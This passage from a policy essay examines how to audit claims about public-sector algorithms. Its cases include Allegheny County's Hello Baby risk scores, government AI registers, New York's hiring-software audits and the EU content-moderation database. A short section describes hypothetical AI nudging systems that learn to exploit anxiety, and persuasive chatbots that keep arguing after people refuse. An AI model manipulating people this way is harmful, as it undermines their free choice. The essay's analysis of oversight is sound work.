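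The update also reports that no family objected to being contacted. That is encouraging, but a parent who fears the department may not complain. One mother in the update, Latasha, told hospital staff she needed food and child care, then worried that she had said too much and might lose her children. She gladly accepted help. Another, Destiny, declined in hospital but agreed when an outreach worker contacted her directly, and she says she did not feel pressured. Her log entry would look the same as that of a mother who agreed only to stop the calls.

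### Two swapped figures

The abstract of the model paper swaps the labels for recall and precision, giving a recall of 19.93 per cent and a precision of 54.10 per cent for the top 5 per cent of scores. Recall is the share of all removed children whom the model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged children whom the authorities later removed. Vaithianathan and colleagues state in their results that 19.9 per cent of the flagged group were later removed, which is the precision, and that this group accounted for about 54 per cent of all removals, which is the recall.

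The test data contained 13,155 births, so the top 5 per cent is about 658 children. At the overall rate of 18.13 removals per 1,000 births, the whole test group would have about 238 removals.

| | Removals among the 658 flagged | Share of the 238 removals |
|---|---|---|
| If precision is 19.9% | About 131 | About 55%, close to the reported 54.1% |
| If precision is 54.1% | About 356 | Impossible, since there were only about 238 |

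The county's list of questions and answers has the labels right, although it then describes 20 per cent as around one in four.

The mistake matters to anyone judging how hard the county should press its offer. About four in five of the flagged families were not heading for a removal, but a reader of the abstract would think that more than half were. A caseworker who treated a refusal by one of these families as a warning sign of removal would usually be wrong.

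### What the county promised

Before the launch, the county commissioned two ethics reviews, dated April 2019, and made them public in 2020. Veale, a technology policy researcher, wrote *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families* (2019), and Daro, a specialist in preventing child abuse, wrote *Hello Baby Ethical Review* (2019). Both reviewers were broadly favourable, partly because the services were voluntary, but they also saw ways a voluntary service could lead to a compulsory one.

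Veale pointed out that a family that accepts help comes into closer contact with people who may report it. He asked the county to pledge that it would use the scores only to offer support. Allegheny County DHS promised in its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) that scores would never be used in decisions about child welfare reports or investigations, and that opting out, refusing or leaving would not affect a family's child welfare case. But in an appendix, it described the second promise as its "current thinking", with details to follow in guidelines.

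The department conceded that a caseworker might infer a family's risk from its participation in certain Hello Baby services. It argued that other routes into the programme, such as hospital referrals, reduce this danger. Those routes make the inference less certain, but the top tier is for families with serious problems, however they arrive, so a caseworker could still learn something from a family's placement in it.

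Allegheny County DHS expected about 40 per cent of the families in the top tier to already have an active child welfare case when the baby was born. Daro asked whether knowing a family's history would make providers more likely to report parents who refused services or dropped out. The department answers that nobody will report a family simply for declining. It answers "Possibly" when asked whether accepting help raises the risk of a report, because visiting professionals must by law report any maltreatment they see.

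This result is hard to assess with the baseline test, which measures the harm from refusing. Here the known risk comes from accepting, and a parent can avoid it by saying no. The risk does not make the offer coercive, but the parent needs to know about it to make a free choice.

Veale also wanted the pledge to bind the county. He suggested making it public, letting outsiders challenge breaches, and barring the county from changing it without notice. The formal response passed this request to a local task force on public algorithms. The list of questions and answers goes further and commits the department to the recommendation. But the pledge it gives covers the programme as described there "and updated over time", and it offers outsiders no means of enforcement. The pledge is public, as Veale suggested, but does little to meet his other conditions.

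### Deleting scores or keeping them

Veale recommended that the county delete each score once it was no longer needed, so that it could not become a black mark on a family's file. He admitted that deletion gives limited protection. The model always produces the same score from the same data, and the county should keep a copy of the model for audits, so anyone with that copy and the family's records could "trivially" recalculate a deleted score.

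Allegheny County DHS has made conflicting statements about deletion. It tells parents that it will not keep the information the algorithm generates, on paper or electronically. In its formal response to the reviewers, it says that providers will receive no scores, but that the databases used for scoring will be "maintained permanently" for research and validation. A parent who read only the statement to parents would misunderstand what the county keeps.

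Without a record of the scores, nobody can check whether the model works or whether the county treated similar families alike. An outside custodian could hold them under a code number and release them only for a stated audit. The county would also have to log every run of the model, because an official who can recalculate a score does not need to open the stored one.

### Objections to opting out

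Daro accepted passive consent, in which silence counts as agreement, only if the risk is minimal and written consent is impractical. The county replied that scoring "commits clients to nothing", since families can still refuse the services. It added that it had no institutional review board, the kind of committee that American universities and hospitals use to approve research on people.

NCCPR's *Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022) disputes this reply. NCCPR, an advocacy group that opposes unnecessary removals of children, argues that an opt-in box would be just as practical as an opt-out postcard. It also objects that the choice comes in the first days after a birth, when parents are exhausted and hospital staff hand them piles of forms. Families who miss the chance to opt out can refuse services later but cannot withdraw their data from a score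 that already exists. NCCPR quotes California's social services department, which called scoring all families unethical and a violation of their privacy.

NCCPR exaggerates when it says that parents get only two chances to opt out, because the county also accepts requests online and by phone. Its main objection is still sound. The scoring isn't coercive by the baseline test, since a parent who sends back the postcard loses nothing. But a parent who never noticed the postcard hasn't consented, even if there is proof that nobody forced her.

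The group also doubts that the county's promises would hold after a scandal. It imagines a father who kills his son after Hello Baby gave the family a high score. A caseworker says on television that she would have acted if she had seen the score, and politicians demand that investigators see the scores. This scenario is speculative but plausible, and it explains why Veale wanted outsiders to be able to enforce the promises.

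The number of parents who opt out would be useful evidence. A number near zero might mean that parents approve of scoring or that they don't read postcards, while a high number among families with child welfare cases would suggest distrust. Daro advised the county to count opt-outs and study which parents chose them. The 2023 update gives figures for births, referrals and enrolments but none for opt-outs. The county told Daro that its evaluation would compare families who participate with those who choose not to, but that comparison concerns the services, not the scoring.

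The log could at least show whether the county respected the opt-out period. For each score, an auditor would check that a postcard was sent more than two weeks earlier and that no one asked to opt out. This check became more important in October 2023, when the county added a second algorithm that, Lysy reports, scores families as soon as a hospital refers them. The two-week wait cannot work as before for these families, so the auditor would need a record that the parent agreed to the referral and knew it would lead to a score.

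### An auditable version of the promise

"Refusing has no consequences" is too vague to audit. For Hello Baby, an auditable claim, with its terms fixed in advance, might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Policy | Under version 4 of the guidelines, nobody may report or investigate a family because it refused, and child welfare staff may not open its score or refusal record |
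| Scope | All families with a score of 19 or 20 who received an offer in 2027, for twelve months after the offer |
| Records and their writers | Offers and replies (service providers); access to scores and refusals (the database, with a daily copy to an outside auditor); reports and investigations (child welfare office); removals (the family court) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted by one forbidden access, or by one report or investigation that gives refusal as a reason; supported if complete records contain neither, and refusing raises the investigation rate by less than 1 percentage point; otherwise undecidable |

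Only the court is clearly independent of the county. It would have a record of every removal but not of investigations that ended without one, even though a visit from an investigator is already a serious burden on a family.

The claim includes both a rule about conduct and a limit on outcomes because each can reveal problems that the other misses. Something a colleague said might lead staff to treat families more harshly for refusing, even if the staff obeyed every rule on access. Or one official might break the rule in a single case, which would not show up in the statistics.

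A program should make a separate claim about how persistently its staff contact families. Hello Baby's outreach protocol allows five attempts to reach a mother, and its early plans included the phrase "relentless engagement". Daro found it hard to say in general when such outreach becomes intrusive. According to Lysy, one provider told the federal evaluators that staff struggled with pursuing families who were evidently not interested, but that they had to show their funder they had made every effort. In that case, the duty to keep records may have increased the pressure on families. A claim that staff make at most five attempts, and none after a clear refusal, would be easy to check, at least for texts and calls, because the phone company has its own record of them.

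### Investigations after accepting and refusing

In an invented example, 1,000 families receive an offer. Of the 400 who accept, the county later investigates 24, or 6 per cent. Of the 600 who refuse, it investigates 48, or 8 per cent. The difference is 2 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 400 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 600) ≈ 0.0162.

The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.0162, or about −1.2 to 5.2 percentage points, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a large one. The county could not claim that refusing is safe just because the difference is not statistically significant, since the interval extends far beyond the 1-point limit. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, the auditor would need roughly 2,550 families in each group, but Hello Baby's top-tier providers had enrolled 325 by June 2023.

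More data would not solve the other problem, which is that the two groups differ in ways that have nothing to do with the county's response to a refusal. Suppose the families break down by score as follows:

| Score | Accepted: investigated / total | Refused: investigated / total |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 12 / 300 (4%) | 12 / 300 (4%) |
| 20 | 12 / 100 (12%) | 36 / 300 (12%) |
| Both | 24 / 400 (6%) | 48 / 600 (8%) |

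At each score, the county investigates both groups at the same rate. The overall difference arises only because families with a score of 20 refuse more often. An auditor could not see this if the county had deleted the scores. Even families with the same score can differ if, for instance, one already has an open case.

An investigation that starts before a family is offered the program cannot be a punishment for refusing it, so the auditor should count only later ones. Allegheny County's *Hello Baby*, a set of slides on the evaluation, covers 495 children born in 2021 whom the model placed in the highest tier. For 177 of them, the first recorded event after birth was an investigation. Across all tiers, half of such first investigations began within about 13.5 days of birth, while the median time to a first contact with Hello Baby was 28 days. A mother whom the county is already investigating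 may still find it harder to refuse the offer.

### What access logs would add

Allegheny County DHS promises audits to ensure that only the analysts who run the model and the staff who support the programme see a family's service level. An access log for these audits would record who opened which file, when, why and in what role.

Suppose the auditor checks the 48 families who refused and later faced an investigation, and finds that child welfare staff opened three of their Hello Baby files. Staff opened two of the files after the investigation had begun and the third the day before it began. All three cases break the rule and so contradict the claim, however small the difference in investigation rates. The third case is the most worrying because the file could have prompted the investigation. The auditor would then read the original report to see whether something else, such as a neighbour's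 call, better explains the investigation.

If the log contained no such access, that would be good evidence that staff did not consult the files, but they could have learned of a refusal in other ways, such as a casual remark from an outreach worker. Hello Baby staff may also work directly with a family's child welfare caseworker if the family agrees, and the caseworker will probably notice if the family later leaves the programme. The county could reduce this risk by having providers report only the total number of refusals and not share which families refused.

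### What a comparison group would add

Comparing families who refuse with families who accept also uses the wrong baseline. If Hello Baby works, those who accept will face fewer investigations because they received help. Those who refuse miss that benefit, but nobody has punished them. The coercion test compares how a family fares after refusing with how the same family would have fared if the county had never made the offer.

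The county's original plan might have come close to this comparison. Veale describes a randomised trial in which 240 high-risk babies a year would receive the targeted offer and 110 would not. He doubted that withholding help from those 110 was proportionate, and suggested comparing families at other hospitals instead. The evaluators eventually compared children born before and after the programme began.

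Even a randomised trial would not fully answer the question, because investigations caused by refusing an offer could be offset by those the help prevented. Suppose that 1,000 similar families receive no offer and the county investigates 72 of them, the same number as in the group with an offer. Without the offer, the 400 who accepted might have had 36 investigations and the 600 who refused might also have had 36. In that case the help prevented 12 investigations and refusing caused 12, leaving the total unchanged.

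Nobody knows which of the families without an offer would have refused one. Researchers who estimate a programme's benefit from such a trial usually assume that an offer has no effect on people who turn it down. An auditor cannot assume this, because it is the claim she is testing. She could use earlier records to predict which families would refuse, and compare those families across the two groups. Together with access logs and the stated reasons for each investigation, this comparison could show that a hidden penalty is unlikely, though it would not rule one out.

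### What the evaluations found

Chapin Hall and the Urban Institute evaluated Hello Baby. Daro worked at Chapin Hall, a research centre, when she wrote her review. In their conference abstract, *Hello Baby*, Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026) report strong evidence of an effect on investigations and on substantiated investigations (those that confirmed maltreatment), but no such evidence for foster care placements. They add that a stronger causal claim would require the effect to last.

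Allegheny County's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) cites the evaluation as evidence that investigations and confirmed cases fell. It also credits Hello Baby, among other initiatives, with the county's progress in reducing placements, although Huhr and colleagues found no effect on placements.

The fall in investigations is weak evidence against coercion. In the programme's first years, most of the families the model selected for outreach did not enrol, so routinely investigating them might have pushed the total up. But the programme began during the pandemic, which changed much else in families' lives, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate families who refused from families who accepted. If a few dozen families were penalised for refusing, the county's totals could easily fail to show it.

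The people who refuse an intervention are the hardest to interview, though they know the most about refusing. The 2023 update cites the evaluators' finding that clients felt safe asking for help, but clients are people who accepted the service. According to the Allegheny County slides, the evaluators planned focus groups with parents who had declined the top tier, and in 2024 they still intended to pursue such parents. It would help to ask these parents what they expected to happen when they declined, because the operator's logs cannot record that.

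### Whether nudges work in the open

An operator can steer people without threatening anyone, for example by setting a default. Several experiments suggest that defaults work even on people who notice them. If so, a default can still work after the operator discloses it, and the operator has less reason to hide its methods.

*Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. The form had a preselected answer, or default. The researchers told some people about the default beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them revise their choices. The default continued to influence both groups. *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns and colleagues, 2018) found much the same in a laboratory experiment with contributions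 to climate protection. Telling people that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both did not significantly weaken its effect.

Kroese, Marchiori and de Ridder (2016) moved healthier food next to the till in snack shops at Dutch railway stations. Sales of the healthier products rose, including in a shop with a sign that explained the purpose.

These results remove an excuse for secrecy, but they don't show that disclosure protects people. Some participants may have ignored the notice, and others may have understood it but found it easier to keep the default. The stakes were also low. A parent who learns in a maternity ward that the county will search her jail and child welfare records might react differently. Hello Baby could find out by testing two versions of its postcard, one vague and one explicit about the records, and publishing how many parents opted out after each.

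### When software adapts the nudge

With an ordinary default, an auditor can look at one form and know what everyone saw. *AI-Enhanced Nudging in Public Policy* (2025) considers systems that learn each person's preferences and choose the technique most likely to work on them. The paper argues that nudges that fit people's own goals could respect them more than a single nudge for everyone, but that governments probably cannot copy the success of private companies. It predicts that personalised nudges will be less effective in public policy and that their failures will have graver consequences.

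Publication is less informative when messages are personalised. Suppose the heating grant system has learned that some people respond to deadlines and others to news of what their neighbours do. The council might publish only that the system "chooses the most suitable message". To check for manipulation, an auditor would need the text each person received, the alternatives, the data behind the choice and the goal set for the system. A system designed to increase completed claims may learn to exploit anxiety even if nobody at the council decided that it should.

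Software can also influence people through conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Persuasion this effective doesn't require a penalty. A person who declines to donate keeps her money and loses nothing she was due, so the request passes the baseline test however skilfully the software makes it.

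A council could use a chatbot with this ability to talk people into a programme that does them little good, and still truthfully describe the chatbot as non-coercive. Proof that people could safely refuse would not reveal this problem. An auditor would need the full conversations and the council's instructions to the chatbot, to check whether the chatbot's claims were true and whether it kept arguing after someone said no. She could also ask a random sample of the people who agreed, a month later and without the chatbot present, whether they would make the same choice again.

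## How complete are the records?

A council could leave an auditor uninformed without writing anything false. It might leave a chatbot off its algorithm register, in which case the auditor may not know there are conversations to read. It might register the chatbot but skip the question about which data it uses. Or its log might omit every conversation in which the person closed the window early, which would remove most of the refusals.

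Each gap calls for a different check. To find an unlisted system, the auditor has to compare the register with another list, such as the council's contracts. Anyone can see an empty field. Even a hash chain that protects every entry in a log can't reveal an event that was never logged, so to find one she needs a record that someone else kept.

### Systems that never reach the register

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard started slowly. In 2022, a House of Lords committee said that without a central register it was "virtually impossible" to find out where and how the justice system used AI, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI in justice*. Two years later, Computer Weekly reports, the standard's public repository held seven records. Only eight of the 32 organisations that answered a National Audit Office survey said they always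 or usually complied with the standard.

In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published relatively few records by January 2025 and that slow progress put public trust at risk, according to Envirotec's *Significant challenges obstruct plans to use AI to support the public sector* (2025). The committee also called for better compliance with the standard.

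The number of published records has since risen, reaching 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. On 28 November 2025, a minister had told Parliament that public bodies had published "over 36" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). Either departments published most of their records within a few months, or the minister was using an old figure. According to the OECD article, the government kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool in scope that its departments had identified by March 2025.

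This is progress, but the promise covered only the tools that departments had themselves identified. It also excluded the public bodies attached to those departments, many of which must follow the standard too. Outsiders cannot calculate what share of all tools the 125 records cover, because the government does not know the total. No single compulsory mechanism counts every AI tool in operation, according to another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*.

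Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) puts the British public sector's AI contracts at about 1,500, worth £3.35 billion. Dividing 125 by 1,500 wouldn't show how complete the records are, because one contract may supply several tools and another may supply none that the standard covers. It would be more useful to go through the contracts individually. For each one that buys software to help officials make decisions about people, an auditor could ask for the matching record or the reason there is none.

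Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries. The entries come from 42 organisations, although the federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Some of the others may not use AI, but the register doesn't show which ones.

At least one well-known system, Chinook, does not appear by name. Canada's immigration department uses this software to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. Das and colleagues cannot tell whether the department left Chinook out or listed it under another description. Either way, a rejected student who has read about Chinook in the news cannot find it.

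The register also includes systems that are not yet in use. Of its 409 entries, 44 per cent are in development and 39 per cent are in production. The total is therefore higher than the number of systems in use, and the register may still leave out some of the most important ones.

### Agencies that do not say

Missing disclosures are easier to identify in Australia, because its statutes show which agencies may automate decisions. Its freedom of information law also requires agencies to publish the rules and practices they use to make decisions that affect the public. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees that law, checked whether agencies were telling people about automation.

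The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* identified 64 statutes with provisions that allow automated decisions, and 23 agencies that held this power. The reviewers then searched each agency's website much as an ordinary person might, with the site's own search box and a few Google queries, and did not ask the agencies anything.

Four agencies disclosed that they automate decisions: the tax office, the welfare agency Services Australia, and the departments responsible for veterans and for health. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten said nothing about it. No agency had published a policy on when and how it automates decisions, although one referred to having such a policy.

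The OAIC stresses that having the power to automate decisions does not prove that an agency uses it, so some of the ten silent agencies may have had nothing to disclose. At least one did have something to disclose, a regulator whose online portal calculates fees automatically. On its website, the regulator said only that it does not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. That may well be true, since calculating a fee need not involve AI, but it would give most readers the wrong impression.

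The reviewers also looked for outside evidence of automation, such as news articles and independent reports. According to the OAIC's main text, this search probably revealed two more agencies that automate decisions, but its results table marks three. Combining the table's two sets of findings gives the following.

| | Outside evidence found | No outside evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| Agency disclosed automation | 3 | 1 |
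| Agency did not disclose it | 3 | 16 |

These counts allow a rough estimate of how many agencies automate decisions without disclosing it. The outside search found three of the four agencies that had disclosed automation, and three more that had not. If it found the same share of both groups, there are about four undisclosed users. That would make about eight users in total, half of which disclosed it. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many in a second catch carry marks.

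With such small numbers, the estimate could easily be wrong by several agencies. It also assumes that agencies that don't disclose their AI use attract as much outside attention as those that do. They probably attract less, in which case the search missed more of them and their true number is higher than the estimate.

### When operators decide whether a duty applies

From 10 December 2026, Australian law will require federal agencies and private organisations with an annual turnover above 3 million Australian dollars, along with some smaller ones, to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026) sets out three conditions for this requirement. The organisation must use software that either makes a decision by itself or does work "substantially and directly related" to the decision. The decision must be one that could reasonably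 be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly. The software must also use personal information.

The duty covers more than fully automated decisions. If a housing department's software ranks applicants and an official makes the final choice, the department may still have to disclose the ranking. The OAIC's guidance generally covers machine learning results used in significant decisions unless people extensively oversee and control those results, according to Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026).

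The OAIC also considered people who never learn that software has passed them over. In its consultation, it described a platform that shows an advertisement for an engineering job mainly to men, so a woman with the right degree never sees it. According to an article on Mondaq, the example suggests that the OAIC was open to treating such intermediate steps as decisions.

An organisation only has to describe the kinds of personal information its programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or help to make. It does not have to name each system, publish the rule it applies or report how often it is wrong. The organisation may also withhold information if disclosure would harm its commercial interests, but not if it would merely attract criticism, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026).

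The phrase "substantially and directly" is the weak point, because the organisation itself judges, at least at first, whether it applies. New York City has tried a disclosure law with a similar loophole. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An independent auditor must test the tool every year for bias by race and sex, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. But the law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the tool's output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides the rest.

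For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits of hiring software and notices to candidates. Eighteen employers, or 4.6 per cent, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. An employer that posted no audit might be breaking the law, might not use such software, or might have decided that its software only advises its recruiters. The investigators could not tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance".

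The audits that did appear reported suspiciously good results. Their main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the women's ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above that. Perhaps most hiring software meets this threshold, but an employer with a poor result also has a strong reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to its tool.

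The city did little to check whether companies complied with the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the responsible city department's enforcement. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied heavily on complaints but had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

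New York's count of two complaints is little reassurance, because most candidates had probably never seen a notice about the software, and those who did complain may have had their calls sent elsewhere.

### Entries with little in them

A system that appears on a register may still be hard to check. Das and colleagues examined the Canadian entries using a framework covering an algorithm's data and uncertainty, the administration around it, and the discretion of the people who use it. They counted the fields with fixed answers and coded the written descriptions by hand. One author did the first coding and discussed it with the other three, but they did not measure how often independent coders would agree, so the counts are more reliable than the judgements about tone. The study covers only what departments wrote, not how the systems work in practice.

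The entries leave 24.4 per cent of the systems' data sources unspecified. Others give vague answers, such as "internal documents". In the heating grant case, a household could not tell from such an answer whether the council had used the household's housing benefit file, so it would not know which record to check for mistakes.

The entries rarely describe how staff learn to interpret a system's results or recognise its failures. Many don't mention that the system could be wrong, even when it classifies or summarises, tasks that always involve some error. For instance, the entry for a system that checks identity documents when people apply for a social insurance number describes the system as working "when certain criteria are met", but does not mention blurred photographs or new types of forgery, which someone has to deal with when the software cannot.

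Departments designed 86.3 per cent of the listed systems for their own employees. Many of these are harmless office tools, such as translation software and chatbots that search internal documents, but the category also includes systems whose results affect the public. Border agency officials use Fuzzy Search to flag travellers and goods as high-risk, and a traveller may miss a flight as a result. The system draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other on the register. Its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags or whether they may ignore them.

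An outsider might look for those details in an impact assessment. Canada requires one for automated decision systems and expects departments to publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a separate count of 303 automated tools, with public government assessments found for only 4 per cent. Some of the others may not have needed an assessment, so this is not a compliance rate, but it does mean outsiders usually have nothing to consult beyond the register.

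British records have fields for more, including technical details, human oversight and risks. Suppliers have to give departments enough information to fill in the fields, but in the November 2025 answer the minister also mentioned exemptions for commercially sensitive material. An exemption does less damage if the department states in the field that it has withheld something and why. Readers can challenge a stated refusal more easily than a blank, which could equally mean that nobody knew the answer.

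### The largest public log

Completeness is harder to check for records of single events than for registers of systems. The European Union runs the largest public log of such events. Since September 2023, very large platforms have had to send the European Commission's public database a copy, without personal data, of every statement of reasons they owe a restricted user under the Digital Services Act. The requirement has covered most other platforms since February 2024, though the smallest firms are exempt. The database holds billions of statements.

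Every platform fills in the same fields for each statement, which should make comparison easy. The fields cover the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground, the category of content and the use of automation. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2024) compares 156 million statements from social media platforms over two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, and X reported making every decision without automation.

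TikTok may intervene far more often than X, or the two companies may count differently. For example, one may file a statement for each deleted comment and the other a single statement for a whole account. X may also have failed to report many of its decisions. An analyst cannot tell from the database alone which explanation is right, and one who took the figures at face value could mistake missing records for a tolerant policy.

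To look for such gaps, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, compared all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all for X. Trujillo and colleagues partly blame the database's structure, which did not entirely suit what the platforms had to report. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the form left platforms too much discretion. This fits Brandes's smaller finding that many statements give no real explanation of why a rule applied.

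The Commission responded in November 2024 by adopting standard templates for the platforms' transparency reports. Platforms have had to collect their figures in the new format since July 2025, and the first reports using it were due in early 2026. The templates fix the categories and reporting periods, and the Commission adjusted the database's categories to match. Researchers no longer have to guess whether one platform's "harmful speech" corresponds to another's "hate", or reconcile reporting periods that don't match. It is also much easier to notice if a platform reports 10,000 removals in a category for which the database has 2,000.

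The templates usefully make the records more consistent, but the platform still writes both the report and the database entries. If its software fails to record a type of restriction, that restriction will be missing from both, and comparing them won't reveal the omission.

The database also leaves out decisions not to act, because the law requires a statement only for a restriction. If a woman reports a threat and the platform leaves it online, she should hear back from the platform, but the database will have no entry for the decision. Researchers can use the database to look for excessive moderation, but it is far less useful for finding people whom the platform should have protected.

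Every restricted user should have received a statement, which is a record independent of the database. To test for missing entries, an auditor could ask a few thousand volunteers for their statements and look for each one in the database. At present the match would often be uncertain, because the public entries contain no personal data and thousands of them may look alike. The check would be simple if platforms printed the same reference number on the user's statement and the public entry, but it would still miss restrictions that a platform never told the user about.

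### What a full record is worth

An incomplete record can be biased as well as less precise than the full one. Research on nudges, the small changes in wording or presentation that governments use to influence behaviour, shows how large the bias can be.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the results of 126 randomised trials from two large American nudge units, the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team. The trials covered 23 million people and included published and unpublished work. Many tested letters, emails or texts that asked people to do something specific, such as sign up for a programme. The paper compares these 126 trials with 26 nudge trials from academic journals.

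| | Journal trials | Nudge-unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in the share of people who act | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Rise relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |

The average effect in the journals was about six times as large. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 per cent of the difference. Some of the rest arose because the two groups of trials tested different nudges on different behaviour.

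Selective publication can exaggerate an average effect even if every published study is honest. Suppose a letter raises sign-ups by exactly 1.4 points and many researchers test it, each with a sample so small that the standard error is 3 points. An estimate is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 3, or about 5.9 points. Roughly 7 per cent of the trials will exceed that threshold by chance. If journals publish only those trials, the average published effect will be about 7.2 points, five times the true effect. With a standard error of 0.3 points, the threshold falls to 0.6, almost every trial exceeds it, and the published average stays close to 1.4. The nudge units mostly ran large trials, but their main protection against this exaggeration was that someone had kept the disappointing results.

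If the council with the heating grant texts 8,800 people, it will budget for about 766 extra claims if it uses the journals' average, but about 123 if it uses the nudge units' average. Neither is a forecast for this grant, since both averages cover many kinds of behaviour. But a council that believed the first figure might cancel its home visits, thinking that texts would be enough.

New York's posted audits raise the same suspicion, because employers with good results had more reason to post them. Nobody has the full set of New York audits, so a researcher could compare the posted ratios with the unposted ones only if the law required employers to hand over both.

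### The defence that registers are young

In fairness to officials, most of these records are new. Canada's register is in its first edition. Britain went from seven records to 125 in about two years, and the EU fixed some faults in its reporting system soon after researchers found them. In Australia, the OAIC admits that its guidelines on publication did not mention automated decisions, so some agencies may not have realised they had to disclose them. The OAIC has since drafted new guidelines, and the Law Council of Australia's *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines* notes that they follow the review's call for agencies to publish their policies.

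The newness of a disclosure system explains a clumsy form or a missing instruction better than it explains a failure to disclose. Australia has allowed computers to make social security decisions since 2001, so its agencies have had over two decades to tell the public, including the years after Robodebt showed how automation could harm people on benefits. New York's law had been in force for about two years by the end of the period the Comptroller reviewed, and the city still could not say how many employers it applied to.

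A growing number of entries is also weak evidence of better coverage. If a government lists 50 of its 500 tools, its register covers 10 per cent of them. If it later lists 125 of 2,000, the register has more than doubled in length but covers only about 6 per cent. Britain may be doing far better than that, but nobody can know without a count of its tools.

Outsiders should also check whether old entries improve or quietly disappear. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes an Australian project that saves dated copies of agencies' AI transparency statements and compares the wording over time, so outsiders can see what an agency has deleted.

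### What would make operators fill the gaps

Operators have an incentive to disclose little. Publishing a full entry takes a team several hours and gives journalists something to criticise, and the team can usually avoid both by publishing nothing. The most careful operators will therefore tend to have the fullest records and, as a result, attract the most complaints, while the public learns least about the careless ones.

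The easiest remedy is to require every body to answer, even if it has nothing to list. The OAIC recommends that every agency with the power to automate decisions publish whether it does so. Publishing a statement such as "we do not automate any decisions" gives others a claim they can disprove if, for example, a fee calculator turns up later. The same rule in Canada would show which of the 160 or so absent organisations have no AI and which have not replied.

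A government could also encourage complete records by refusing to pay for decision software until the software had an entry in its register. The supplier and the department would then both want the entry finished, and an auditor could compare the finance office's list of payments with the register. The rule would have to cover internal budgets as well, because departments build some software themselves, including 43.3 per cent of the listed systems in Canada.

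Australia's freedom of information act already contains a stronger incentive to publish rules, which could apply to automated decisions. Under the act, a person must not suffer because of an unpublished rule if she could lawfully have avoided the harm by knowing about it. Suppose a benefits system automatically suspends anyone who reports their income more than two days late, and the agency has never published this rule. A mother who reports three days late could argue that she would have been on time if she had known, so the agency cannot hold the rule against her. If courts accepted such arguments, an agency would risk losing cases by keeping a rule unpublished, but only when the people affected discovered that the rule existed.

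Regulators also need the staff and the duty to investigate without waiting for complaints. New York's experience suggests that regulators can't rely on complaints when people don't know that software assessed them. A regulator could pick employers at random each year and require them to list their hiring software and explain why they consider any of it exempt. Others could then test legal judgements that employers would otherwise make privately.

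Penalties have to be large enough to make employers publish unfavorable audits. New York can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.6 may fear a discrimination lawsuit far more than those fines, and will be tempted to post nothing. Higher fines would help. So would requiring employers to tell the city when they hire an auditor, before anyone knows the result, because the city could then see which audits had begun but were never published.

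## Do published metrics stay reliable once they matter?

Even a government with complete records would summarise them in a few numbers, and officials would try to improve those numbers if budgets or jobs depended on them. Campbell's law, from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more its use distorts the activity it measures.

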